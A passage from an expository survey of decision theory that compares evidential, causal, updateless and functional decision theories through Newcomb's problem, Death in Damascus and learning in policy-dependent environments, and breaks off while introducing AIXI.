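Causal theorists accept the first two premises but reject the third because the two groups faced boxes with different contents. A one-boxer is rich because the predictor left her $1 million, and she could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of success is a fair test of rationality, but Neal gives a case in which the comparison favors causal theorists.

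In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a population, based on what the majority would do. You know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you have no idea which. If you see yourself as typical, your choice should make you 80% confident that the majority chooses the same way. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But if anyone finds a million in the opaque box, everyone does, so the two-boxers in any population are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers.

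This is Emmy's example with boxes. It considerably weakens the argument from wealth but does not refute it, because a one-boxer can compare people across many populations. Most one-boxers live in populations where everyone gets the million, so on average they are still far richer than two-boxers. Which comparison matters depends on whether your choice should count as evidence about the population you are in, which is the original dispute.

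Sjölander makes the idea of doing well more precise by asking which decision theory would give the highest average payoff if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, for instance through education. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if agents' relevant beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts.

The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor may pick up signs of the theory itself, perhaps from body language or brain activity. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes. CDT gains the small prize *x* but loses the large prize *z* with additional probability Δ, so it does better when

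$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. If the predictor uses only birthplace and brain volume, teaching everyone CDT would not change its predictions, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would do better, even if the predictor had been right 77% of the time before. If the predictor can detect which theory people follow, Δ may be close to 1, in which case EDT does far better. Both sides can therefore be right about the predictor they have in mind. However, an individual facing the boxes cannot use Sjölander's measure to decide what to do, because nobody is about to change her decision theory and the prediction with it.

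### Why a causal theorist might take one box

Spohn, who opposes act probabilities, has argued that causal theorists should take one box after all. His argument turns on when the decision happens:

1. A causal theorist should consider the effects of her decision as well as those of the act that follows from it.
2. Thinking about the boxes only brings out a view that she already held, so in effect she made the decision before the prediction.
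3. The predictor responded to that decision.
4. So deciding on one box is what causes the million to be there, and she should decide on one box.

Neal rejects the second step because people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Another difficulty is that if the step is true, a person standing at the boxes is discovering her decision, and it is unclear how advice would help her.

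The argument is more convincing before the prediction is made. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent who can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, because signing can cause it to predict that she will take one box. She refuses if the prediction has already been made. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract at either time, since she will take one box anyway. So under CDT, being a one-boxer can be worthwhile in advance even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Some theorists respond by evaluating whole policies instead of individual acts.

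Neal also describes a case where CDT favors taking one box. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor of human choices would have to simulate each person's thoughts, and that the simulation might be conscious. A person deciding at the boxes could then be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the prediction. The technology to simulate people this way does not exist, but simulating a computer program is much easier, since the predictor might have its source code.

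### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The standard objection to EDT is a medical story. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and Susan, who would enjoy smoking, knows this. (Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats, and an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten, because smoking really does cause cancer.) The objection is:

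1. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so for Susan it is evidence of cancer.
2. EDT therefore tells her not to smoke, provided that she dreads cancer enough.
3. Not smoking does nothing to protect her, so she would give up a pleasure for no benefit.
4. So EDT gives bad advice.

Suppose Susan assigns a value of 1 to smoking and −100 to cancer, and that the probability of cancer is 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she does not. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of −89 and abstaining has one of −10. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the probability of the lesion.

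The tickle defence rejects the first premise. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, Susan can notice that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. The desire is already evidence that she will get cancer, and her choice adds no further evidence. If her probability of cancer given the desire is 0.8 whether or not she smokes, smoking is worth −79 and abstaining −80, so EDT favours smoking, as CDT does.

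Neal doubts that this is why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He also changes the story so that the defence no longer works. In his version, everyone has the same desire to smoke and the same beliefs, but people with the lesion are more likely to follow CDT, and so to smoke. Susan's desire then tells her nothing about whether she has the lesion, so her choice is her first evidence of it.

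Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also promote smoking in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories agree. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a lesion could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. His argument assumes that all rational people have already settled on one rule, which seems doubtful given the decades of argument over Newcomb's problem. Neal's case is therefore coherent, though less decisive than the original. He relies on the intuition that Susan should still smoke, and he allows that an evidential theorist might not share it.

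The tickle defence also creates a problem for evidential theorists who want similar players to cooperate. If Emmy could tell by introspection that her own chance of cooperating was 0.9, she would know which universe she was in, and she would lose her reason to cooperate, so EDT would favor defecting. This does not happen with an exact copy whose choice always matches hers, because whatever she learns about her inclinations, her final choice still gives her further evidence about the copy's.

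Neal's case for taking both boxes extends the lesion story. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in ancestry, religion and reading, where a predictor is somehow right 80% of the time. A resident does not know which of these differences connect her choice to the prediction. Neal argues that if she fully knew the connections, whatever they were, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, so she should also take both without knowing them. The example makes the causal picture vivid, but the argument relies on the same step that Ahmed rejects, from every known case to the unknown one. Neal's paper does more to show that Newcomb's problem could really arise than to settle what to do in it.

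### Acting on evidence over time

Meulemans and colleagues gave two reasons for conditioning on acts, cooperation and the fit with current prediction models. They also argue that taking similarity into account improves prediction. If a Bayesian agent gives the true universe λ prior probability w(λ), its expected total prediction error is at most −log₂ w(λ). This bound is 1 bit for Emmy and 2 bits for an agent that gives probability ¼ to each combination of policy and environment. The difference equals the degree of similarity *S*. The bounds can be loose, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well as uncoupled ones on average, with universes weighted by the agent's own prior.

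This is a good argument for coupled beliefs, but not for EDT. A causal theorist can hold the same beliefs, make the same predictions and still defect, because she does not count an act as evidence when deciding whether to perform it. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in, which a causal theorist would say is their mistake.

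Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the evidential rule for decisions that come in sequence. In the action-evidential version, which Meulemans and colleagues use, the agent predicts its next observation by conditioning on its history and its next act. In the policy-evidential version, it also conditions on everything it plans to do later, including in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one sequential version, because an intervention on a future act provides no evidence about the present.

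The parasite example separates the policy-evidential agent from the action-evidential agent. Each agent may meet a kitten later, and it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows from the start that it would not pet the kitten. It treats this as evidence that it is healthy, so seeing the doctor looks less worthwhile, and it seems to forgo treatment for this reason. The action-evidential agent does not have this evidence until a kitten appears, so it goes to the doctor.

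The policy-evidential version does better when Emmy can pay to learn which universe she is in. Suppose the universes' cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.1 still apply after she has learned the answer. The action-evidential calculation made the information worth buying. On the policy-evidential version, her plan to defect whatever she learns is already evidence that she is in the uncooperative universe, with probability 0.9. Even if the information is free, her expected payoff from getting it is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.36. She therefore does not buy it and cooperates, for an expected payoff of 1.64.

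## Outcomes that depend on the agent's policy or expectations

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that grows surer it will take both boxes expects to find less money, but under CDT taking both is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. In other problems, the ranking of the acts changes. The surer the agent becomes that it will perform an act, the worse that act looks, so deciding on it gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

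### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the standard example into decision theory in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the story to the ninth century or earlier. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because his appointment book already listed the man for Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death compiles the book weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and that people die only if they are in the city the book lists for them. The man knows all this and must decide whether to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus.

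Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 to him, the journey costs 100, and the predictions are perfect. Let *p* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since he thinks Death has foreseen his choice, *p* is also his probability that Death will be in Aleppo. His choice does not cause Death to be in one city or the other, so CDT uses this same probability to evaluate both acts:

$$U(\text{go})=1000(1-p)-100=900-1000p\qquad\qquad U(\text{stay})=1000p$$

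If he is fairly sure he will stay, say *p* = 0.1, going is worth 800 and staying 100. If he is fairly sure he will go, say *p* = 0.8, going is worth 100 and staying 800. Going and staying are equally valuable at *p* = 0.45, where each is worth 450.

EDT avoids this problem. Going is a sure sign that Death is in Aleppo, so EDT assigns going a value of −100 and staying a value of 0. It therefore recommends staying, which saves the man the fare.

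### Choices that survive being made

A choice is ratifiable if an agent who is sure she will make it still expects it to have the best effects. Jeffrey used this idea in the 1980s to argue that an evidential theorist could take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, because an agent who is sure of either choice still expects taking both to gain her an extra $1,000.

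In Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If the man is sure he will stay, going is worth 900 and staying is worth nothing. If he is sure he will go, staying is worth 1,000 and going is worth −100. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a rule requiring ratifiable choices gives no guidance in such cases, although he wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent.

Letting the agent randomise can often restore a ratifiable option. Suppose Death can foresee how likely the man is to go, but not how his coin will land. A policy of going with probability 0.45 is then ratifiable, since both acts are worth 450 to someone who follows it. A slightly higher probability would be better, because a man who goes with probability *p* gets 1900*p* − 2000*p*² on average, which peaks at 451.25 when *p* = 0.475. The test for ratifiability leaves out this small gain because it compares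 the two acts while holding Death's prediction fixed, whereas changing *p* also changes the prediction.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose the agent and another player each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ, and the other player draws its choice from the same policy as the agent. Always choosing A, always choosing B and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable, but they earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average, respectively.

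### Letting credences settle

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time. At each moment the agent evaluates its acts using its current credences, then revises those credences based on the evaluation. Skyrms requires the revision to "seek the good". When there are two acts, this means raising the probability of whichever one looks better.

Suppose the man divides the difference between the two values by 1,000 and moves *p* by a quarter of the result. Starting from *p* = 0.1, the difference is 700, so *p* rises by 0.175 to 0.275. It then rises to 0.3625 and to about 0.406, halving the distance to 0.45 each time. If he instead moves *p* by the whole result, he jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, then back to 0.1, and never settles. So *p* converges only if his adjustments are small enough. Deliberation that seeks the good and changes *p* continuously always settles in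 this problem.

A principle of Joyce's explains why a rational agent should go through this process. An agent should act on its evaluations only if they use all the free evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. The man's discovery that going looks better is free evidence of this kind, because it makes him more likely to go and Death more likely to be in Aleppo. Until he reaches 0.45, he has more such evidence to use.

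Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He thinks that an ideally rational agent would be at the resting point from the beginning, and he uses the process of deliberation only to show that a resting point exists. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, applies similar models to Newcomb's problem and argues that the tickle defence can succeed there, in which case EDT also favors taking both boxes. Making the two theories agree in Death in Damascus requires assumptions that are more questionable.

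### A resting point that gives no advice

When the man's credence that he will go reaches 0.45, going and staying tie, so he has no reason to prefer either. That credence is a belief about what he will do, and it does not follow that he ought to go with a probability of 0.45. Arntzenius thinks he should, by performing a mixed act that matches his credences. Joyce would let him do anything he likes, including tossing a coin of any bias. Armendt advises him to "just pick".

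Armendt also denies that the man must reach the resting point before acting. Thinking takes time, and if the last camel leaves while *p* is still 0.1, he should go, because going is best given his current beliefs. On this view, CDT evaluates acts correctly at every stage of deliberation and needs no extra rule about when to stop.

He uses the same point to defend CDT against a counterexample by the philosopher Andy Egan. In Joyce's version, you have a gun aimed at a despot. Shooting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion. Four in five people with the lesion shoot when they get the chance, and they always miss. Only one in ten of the others shoots, and they always hit. If your initial probability of having the lesion is 0.2, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so CDT favors it. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the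 lesion, and Egan finds it plainly irrational to do something you expect to go wrong.

Armendt replies that Egan stops the deliberation after one step. If you conclude that you will not shoot, your probability of having the lesion falls to about 5%, and shooting looks good again, with an expected utility of about 7.9. The process settles when you assign probability 0.32 to shooting. Egan gives no reason for stopping there after one step, so Armendt's reply succeeds against him.

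More deliberation does not help CDT in a case by Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000, travel to Aleppo is free, and someone offers the man a truly random coin for 1. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it lands. If he buys it and uses it to choose his city, he has an even chance of survival, so his expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. If he doesn't buy it, he is certain to die. But whatever his credences are, CDT gives at least one of the two cities a value of 500 or more, so it does not favor buying the coin at any stage of deliberation.

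Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take this as evidence that CDT leaves out something about how the world depends on the man's choice. They make a similar complaint about the original problem, where a man who picks according to the resting point sometimes pays for the journey even though he knows Death will be waiting when he arrives.

Schwarz describes a case that is awkward for theories that require the agent to deliberate to a resting point. Death predicts the man's choice of city correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. Settling firmly on either city gives him a 40% chance of survival, so he should presumably do that, although neither choice is ratifiable.

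### Environments that respond to a policy

So far the man has chosen once, using probabilities he already had. An agent that faces such a problem repeatedly can instead try to learn what its acts are worth. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, defines a general class of environments for studying this. In an ordinary decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the current state *s* and the action *a*. In a policy-dependent environment, they also depend on the agent's policy π, so the reward is a function R(s, a, π). Two agents that take the same action in the same state can therefore get different results if only one of them usually acts that way.

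Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test a careful driving style against an aggressive one by choosing between them at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style seems well worth the extra travel time. But if the makers then sell thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and cut in front of them. Each journey takes longer than it did in the experiment, and some of the safety gain disappears.

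A policy-dependent environment suits human drivers better than a game between the car and the other drivers, because players in a game respond rationally, while the environment may respond in any way. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study a related setting in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations that never arise. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well across many environments of this kind.

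Bell and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into a repeated task. Let *q* be the probability with which the agent takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows *q* but not the individual choices, and it puts 10 in the opaque box with probability *q*. The transparent box always holds 5. Taking one box therefore pays 10*q* on average, taking both pays 10*q* + 5, and the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5*q*:

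| Probability of taking one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Now consider a learner that scores single acts. It keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each act pays. After taking an act and receiving a reward *r*, it moves the estimate for that act a small step α towards the reward:

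$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha r$$

The learner usually takes the act with the higher estimate, and sometimes tries the other. Suppose it starts by taking one box 90% of the time. It finds that taking both earns about 5 more, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both estimates fall, but taking both still earns 5 more. This continues until the learner almost always takes both boxes and earns about 5 a round. It could have earned 10 by always taking one box, but it estimates only the value of each act under its current policy, so it never compares the two policies.

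This depends on the predictor knowing the agent's habits but not its individual choices. If the predictor instead foresees each choice with 90% accuracy, including the learner's random ones, taking one box yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and taking both yields 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, so the same learner ends up taking one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary decision process. They think the version where the predictor knows only the agent's habits is more realistic for computer programs, which can choose in a way that looks random even to someone who has worked out the probabilities from the source code.

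### Which policies a learner can reach

The theorem mentioned earlier, that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, has two conditions. In the long run, the learner must almost always take acts with nearly the highest estimated value. If its policy converges, its estimates must also converge to the true values of the acts under that policy. Under these conditions, the learner cannot settle on a policy that regularly takes an act worse than some alternative, because its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would move away from that policy.

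Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the next states vary continuously with the policy. They use a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the two players' policies form a Nash equilibrium. A learner playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that randomises independently can therefore settle only on defection.

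A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus with free travel, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the two cities. An epsilon-exploring learner cannot mix evenly because it gives nearly all its probability to the act it currently prefers, so it keeps changing its preference. A softmax learner does better because each act's probability rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues ran one on a version in which survival is worth 10, dying in Aleppo 5, and dying in Damascus 0. It reliably settled on going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided that it reduced the randomness of its choices slowly enough.

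But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners never settle. Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors if the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations of this game, learners cycled through the moves, and epsilon-exploring learners took longer to complete each cycle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners never settle here either, but could not prove it.

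A learner that eventually stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that the acts it keeps taking are equally good, even if an act it has given up is better. Always taking the same act meets this condition, so always taking one box in Newcomb's problem does too. A learner can therefore keep one-boxing, the better policy, because it never finds out that taking both boxes pays more.

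A more dependable remedy is to score policies instead of acts. Earlier work had shown that such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case value, and tested it on a Newcomb problem with prizes of 1 and 10. If the agent takes one box with probability *q* and the predictor has accuracy *R*, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability (2*R* − 1)*q* + 1 − *R*. Raising *q* from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10(2*R* − 1) to the expected contents of the opaque box and reduces the expected payoff from the transparent box by 1. The gain exceeds the loss when *R* is above 0.55, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that point.

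Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Their result shows that an agent chooses better by scoring policies when it already knows how its world responds to them. To learn this from experience, an agent would have to estimate a value for every policy it might follow, and there are far more policies than acts. Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

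### Choosing a policy before looking

A policy can also matter in a single round, when the agent learns something before it acts. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with cards. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *b* that the card is high. Alice loses *b*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *b*² if the card is low and (1 − *b*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he really believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

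Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she conceals it, she loses something unless Bob is already certain that the card is low. Both CDT and EDT therefore tell her to show it. But Bob can work out that she would, so if she had drawn a high card and concealed it, he would have known that it was high. Her possible policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
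|---|---|---|---|
| Always conceal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to concealing whatever card she gets. This holds at any odds that leave the card uncertain. If the card is high with probability *h*, she loses *h*² on average by always concealing it and *h*, which is larger, under each of the other policies. After drawing a low card, though, she can only lose by keeping the commitment.

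Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she should conceal it anyway. An updateless agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before it made its observations, even if it had no chance to commit itself then. Its policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, but it judges the policy by the probabilities it had at the start.

Policies of this kind also limit how a predictor can use its knowledge. Suppose a predictor that never errs will announce whether you are going to give it $10. If you would do whatever it announced, either announcement would come true, so it can get your money by announcing that you will pay. If you would refuse whatever it announced, it can only announce that you will refuse. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a predictor can control people by choosing among the announcements that would come true, but that how people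 would respond determines which announcements those are.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related, but it starts from the question of what depends on a choice. On the definition in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the agent considers each answer its decision algorithm could return, supposes that every copy of the algorithm returns it, and picks the answer with the best effects overall. Where CDT intervenes on the act, FDT intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that the agent computes:

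$$U_{\text{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P\big(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{output}=a)\big)\,u(a,s)$$

If a copy or a predictor computes the same function as the agent, its output changes too in this calculation. Soares and Levinstein call this connection subjunctive dependence. It requires no signal between the two, just as two calculators in different rooms need no signal to both show 4 for 2 + 2.

In the Damascus problem, Death predicts what the man will do by running his decision procedure. If the procedure yields "go", Death is in Aleppo, and the man dies having paid the fare, which leaves him with −100. If it yields "stay", he dies without paying, so under FDT he stays. If he can buy Ahmed's coin, he does. FDT also favors taking one box when the predictor works this way, and cooperating with an exact copy.

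EDT gives the same advice in all these cases, so Soares and Levinstein need other cases to separate the theories. In one, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in only two situations: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

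Given the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so under EDT she values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and she pays. But her algorithm affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites. If the house has termites with probability *t*, people who would refuse lose $1,000,000*t* on average. People who would pay lose that plus $1,000(1 − *t*), because they get letters when their houses are sound. Under FDT she therefore refuses, as she does under CDT.

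Another case separates FDT from CDT without any need for the man's credences to settle. Besides Damascus and Aleppo, which is free to reach this time, he can pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to him. Survival is still worth 1,000:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
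| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is the worst act in every column, so no version of CDT that respects dominance can recommend it. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so climbing gets him 500 and going to either city gets him nothing. Soares and Levinstein regard this as a counterexample to CDT in general. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can give the same kind of reply here, that with Death waiting on Olympus the man would have done even better by staying in Damascus. The example has more force than Newcomb's problem only for someone who finds it more obvious that the man should climb than that one should take only one box.

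### Paying for what did not happen

Critics of UDT object that it can require an agent to give something up for no return in the situation the agent knows it is in. Alice can see that her card is low, but she pays 25 cents for the sake of the case in which it is high.

A bet makes the conflict starker. A reliable predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $2, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If it lands tails, you owe $1, but nothing forces you to pay. The coin lands tails. Should you pay, given that you will never deal with the predictor again and nobody else will know what you did?

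The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 before the toss, and the policy of backing out is worth nothing, so you should pay according to UDT. This violates a principle that many find compelling, that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. Defenders of UDT reply that anyone who follows this principle can never benefit from the bet. Both are right, because paying is the better policy to have before the toss and backing out is the better act afterwards. CDT is compatible with the first point, since it also implies that you should sign a binding contract before the toss if you can. The theories disagree only about what someone should do if they had no chance to sign one.

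The objection also applies to some versions of FDT. The formula above does not specify whether the probabilities *P* already take into account what the agent has observed. If they do, Alice is certain that her card is low, and under FDT she shows it. She conceals it only if she uses the probabilities from before the draw, as Dai's theory requires.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a different difficulty for UDT, which is that the agent's earlier self must foresee every situation in which the policy will apply. An agent that thinks of new possibilities as it goes along has no earlier point of view from which to assess them.

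### What depends on an algorithm

FDT relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose first part is impossible, because it supposes that a fixed function has a different output. Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of what would follow, but reply that the dependencies in their examples are clear. This is plausible for an exact copy of the agent, but less clear for their treatment of another of Egan's cases, in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

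Soares and Levinstein say that there are several ways to model this. If being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, then whether you are one depends on your algorithm's output. Under FDT, you should then not press the button, because if you pressed it you would be a psychopath. If psychopathy is instead a brain condition that influences what people do, like a lesion, then it does not depend on the output in this way, and that argument against pressing fails. The formula is the same in both cases, so the advice depends on what one assumes about psychopathy before applying it.

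Good but imperfect predictors raise the same problem. Soares and Levinstein assume that an accurate predictor must run something close to the agent's own algorithm. But Neal's predictor, which is right 77% of the time, uses birthplace and brain volume and does no reasoning about boxes. Its forecast for a category of people would be the same whatever any one member's algorithm returned, which suggests that the agent should take both boxes. If a predictor were right equally often because it ran a rough simulation of the agent, the agent should perhaps take only one. FDT therefore needs a measure of how similar two computations are, and a rule for how much a change in one's output would change the other's. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over its imperfect copies should fall sharply as they become less similar to it, but they do not know how this would work.

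Philosophers have had mixed reactions to FDT. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares in 2020. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for another journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says he recommended letting them revise it, although he thinks their theory is wrong.

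## Agents that predict one another

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, only one side predicts the other. When both sides predict, it is not obvious that either can succeed. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and each other's source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can predict this and show tails. But the first can predict that too, and will show tails instead. The same reasoning rules out every other pair of choices. If each program tries to find out what the other will do by running it, the program being run will in turn run the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

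*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any ordinary program ever stops, would not help a player in matching pennies predict its opponent. The oracle covers only programs that have no oracle, and the opponent has one too. According to game theory, each player should show heads with probability ½, which is the only Nash equilibrium. This does not explain how two players who start out knowing nothing about each other could arrive at the beliefs that make that choice rational.

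### Learning to predict a learner

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can reach an equilibrium by learning. Their players repeat a known game forever and see every move. As *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) summarises the set-up, each player knows her own payoffs but not the other's. She assigns a starting probability to each policy the other might follow, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and maximises her expected payoff, giving less weight to later rounds. She treats the other's policy as independent of her own.

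The crucial assumption is that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the other player's actual policy. Under this assumption, the theorem implies that for any ε above zero, there almost surely comes a time after which the players behave nearly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

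A grain of truth is enough because the bound described earlier then limits a player's expected total prediction error, however long the game lasts. Her errors must therefore shrink toward zero, so she eventually chooses a best response to nearly correct predictions.

Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round *t*, or until someone else defects before then, and will then defect forever. She is unsure about *t*, which may be infinite. Her best response is to cooperate until she thinks the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first and keep defecting. This is another policy of the same kind, so each player's actual policy is among those the other considers possible. Depending on their priors, they either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

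### The circle of best responses

This example breaks down if the players also consider tit for tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out. Suppose a patient player thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player will start defecting in round 10 and a 10% chance that the other player is playing tit for tat. Her best plan is to defect in round 10 as a precaution, then go back to cooperating if the other player cooperated in that round. This plan is neither tit for tat nor one of the policies that never forgive, so it is outside the set of policies that the other player considers.

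Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the new policy to the other player's hypotheses does not end the problem. The addition changes the other player's beliefs, so that player's best response may then become a policy that the first player has not considered. Adding that policy to the first player's hypotheses may change her best response in turn, and so on. The players need a set of policies that already contains the best responses of players who are uncertain over that same set.

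Very small sets can have this property. If each player is certain of the other's part in a Nash equilibrium, their beliefs are consistent, but they have nothing to learn. Including every possible policy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many policies and no prior can give positive probability to each of them.

### Two impossibility results

For a long time there were reasons to think that no interesting set existed. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements conflict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate his result for repeated games that meet two conditions. No player has a weakly dominant action in a single round, and a player who must reveal her action in advance can secure less than one who sees the other's action first. Matching pennies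 qualifies, since a player who reveals her coin can secure 0 and one who sees the other's coin can secure 1. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because defection is dominant. In games that qualify, no set of policies meets all of these requirements:

- *Learnability.* Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry.* The set stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
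- *Purity.* There is some ε above zero such that, for every randomising policy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives a probability above ε.
- *Consistency.* Each player always has a policy in the set that comes within ε of being a best response.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the first player's best response is deterministic. By symmetry, the set also contains the policy that always shows the opposite coin to hers, which beats her in every round. By learnability, if she faced that policy, she would learn to predict it, match its coin and win, which is a contradiction. Purity extends this argument to players who randomise.

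Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion by disturbing the payoffs. In Wyeth and colleagues' restatement, each player's payoffs change by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. A rational player randomises only if her options are exactly equal in value, which has probability zero after this change. In matching pennies, both players therefore act deterministically. If they could predict each other, the loser would switch, so they never learn to predict each other and never settle into equilibrium.

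### Why AIXI cannot consider itself

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, seems a good candidate for escaping the circle because it considers so many environments. It weights them by the Solomonoff prior, which gives an environment ν the weight

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

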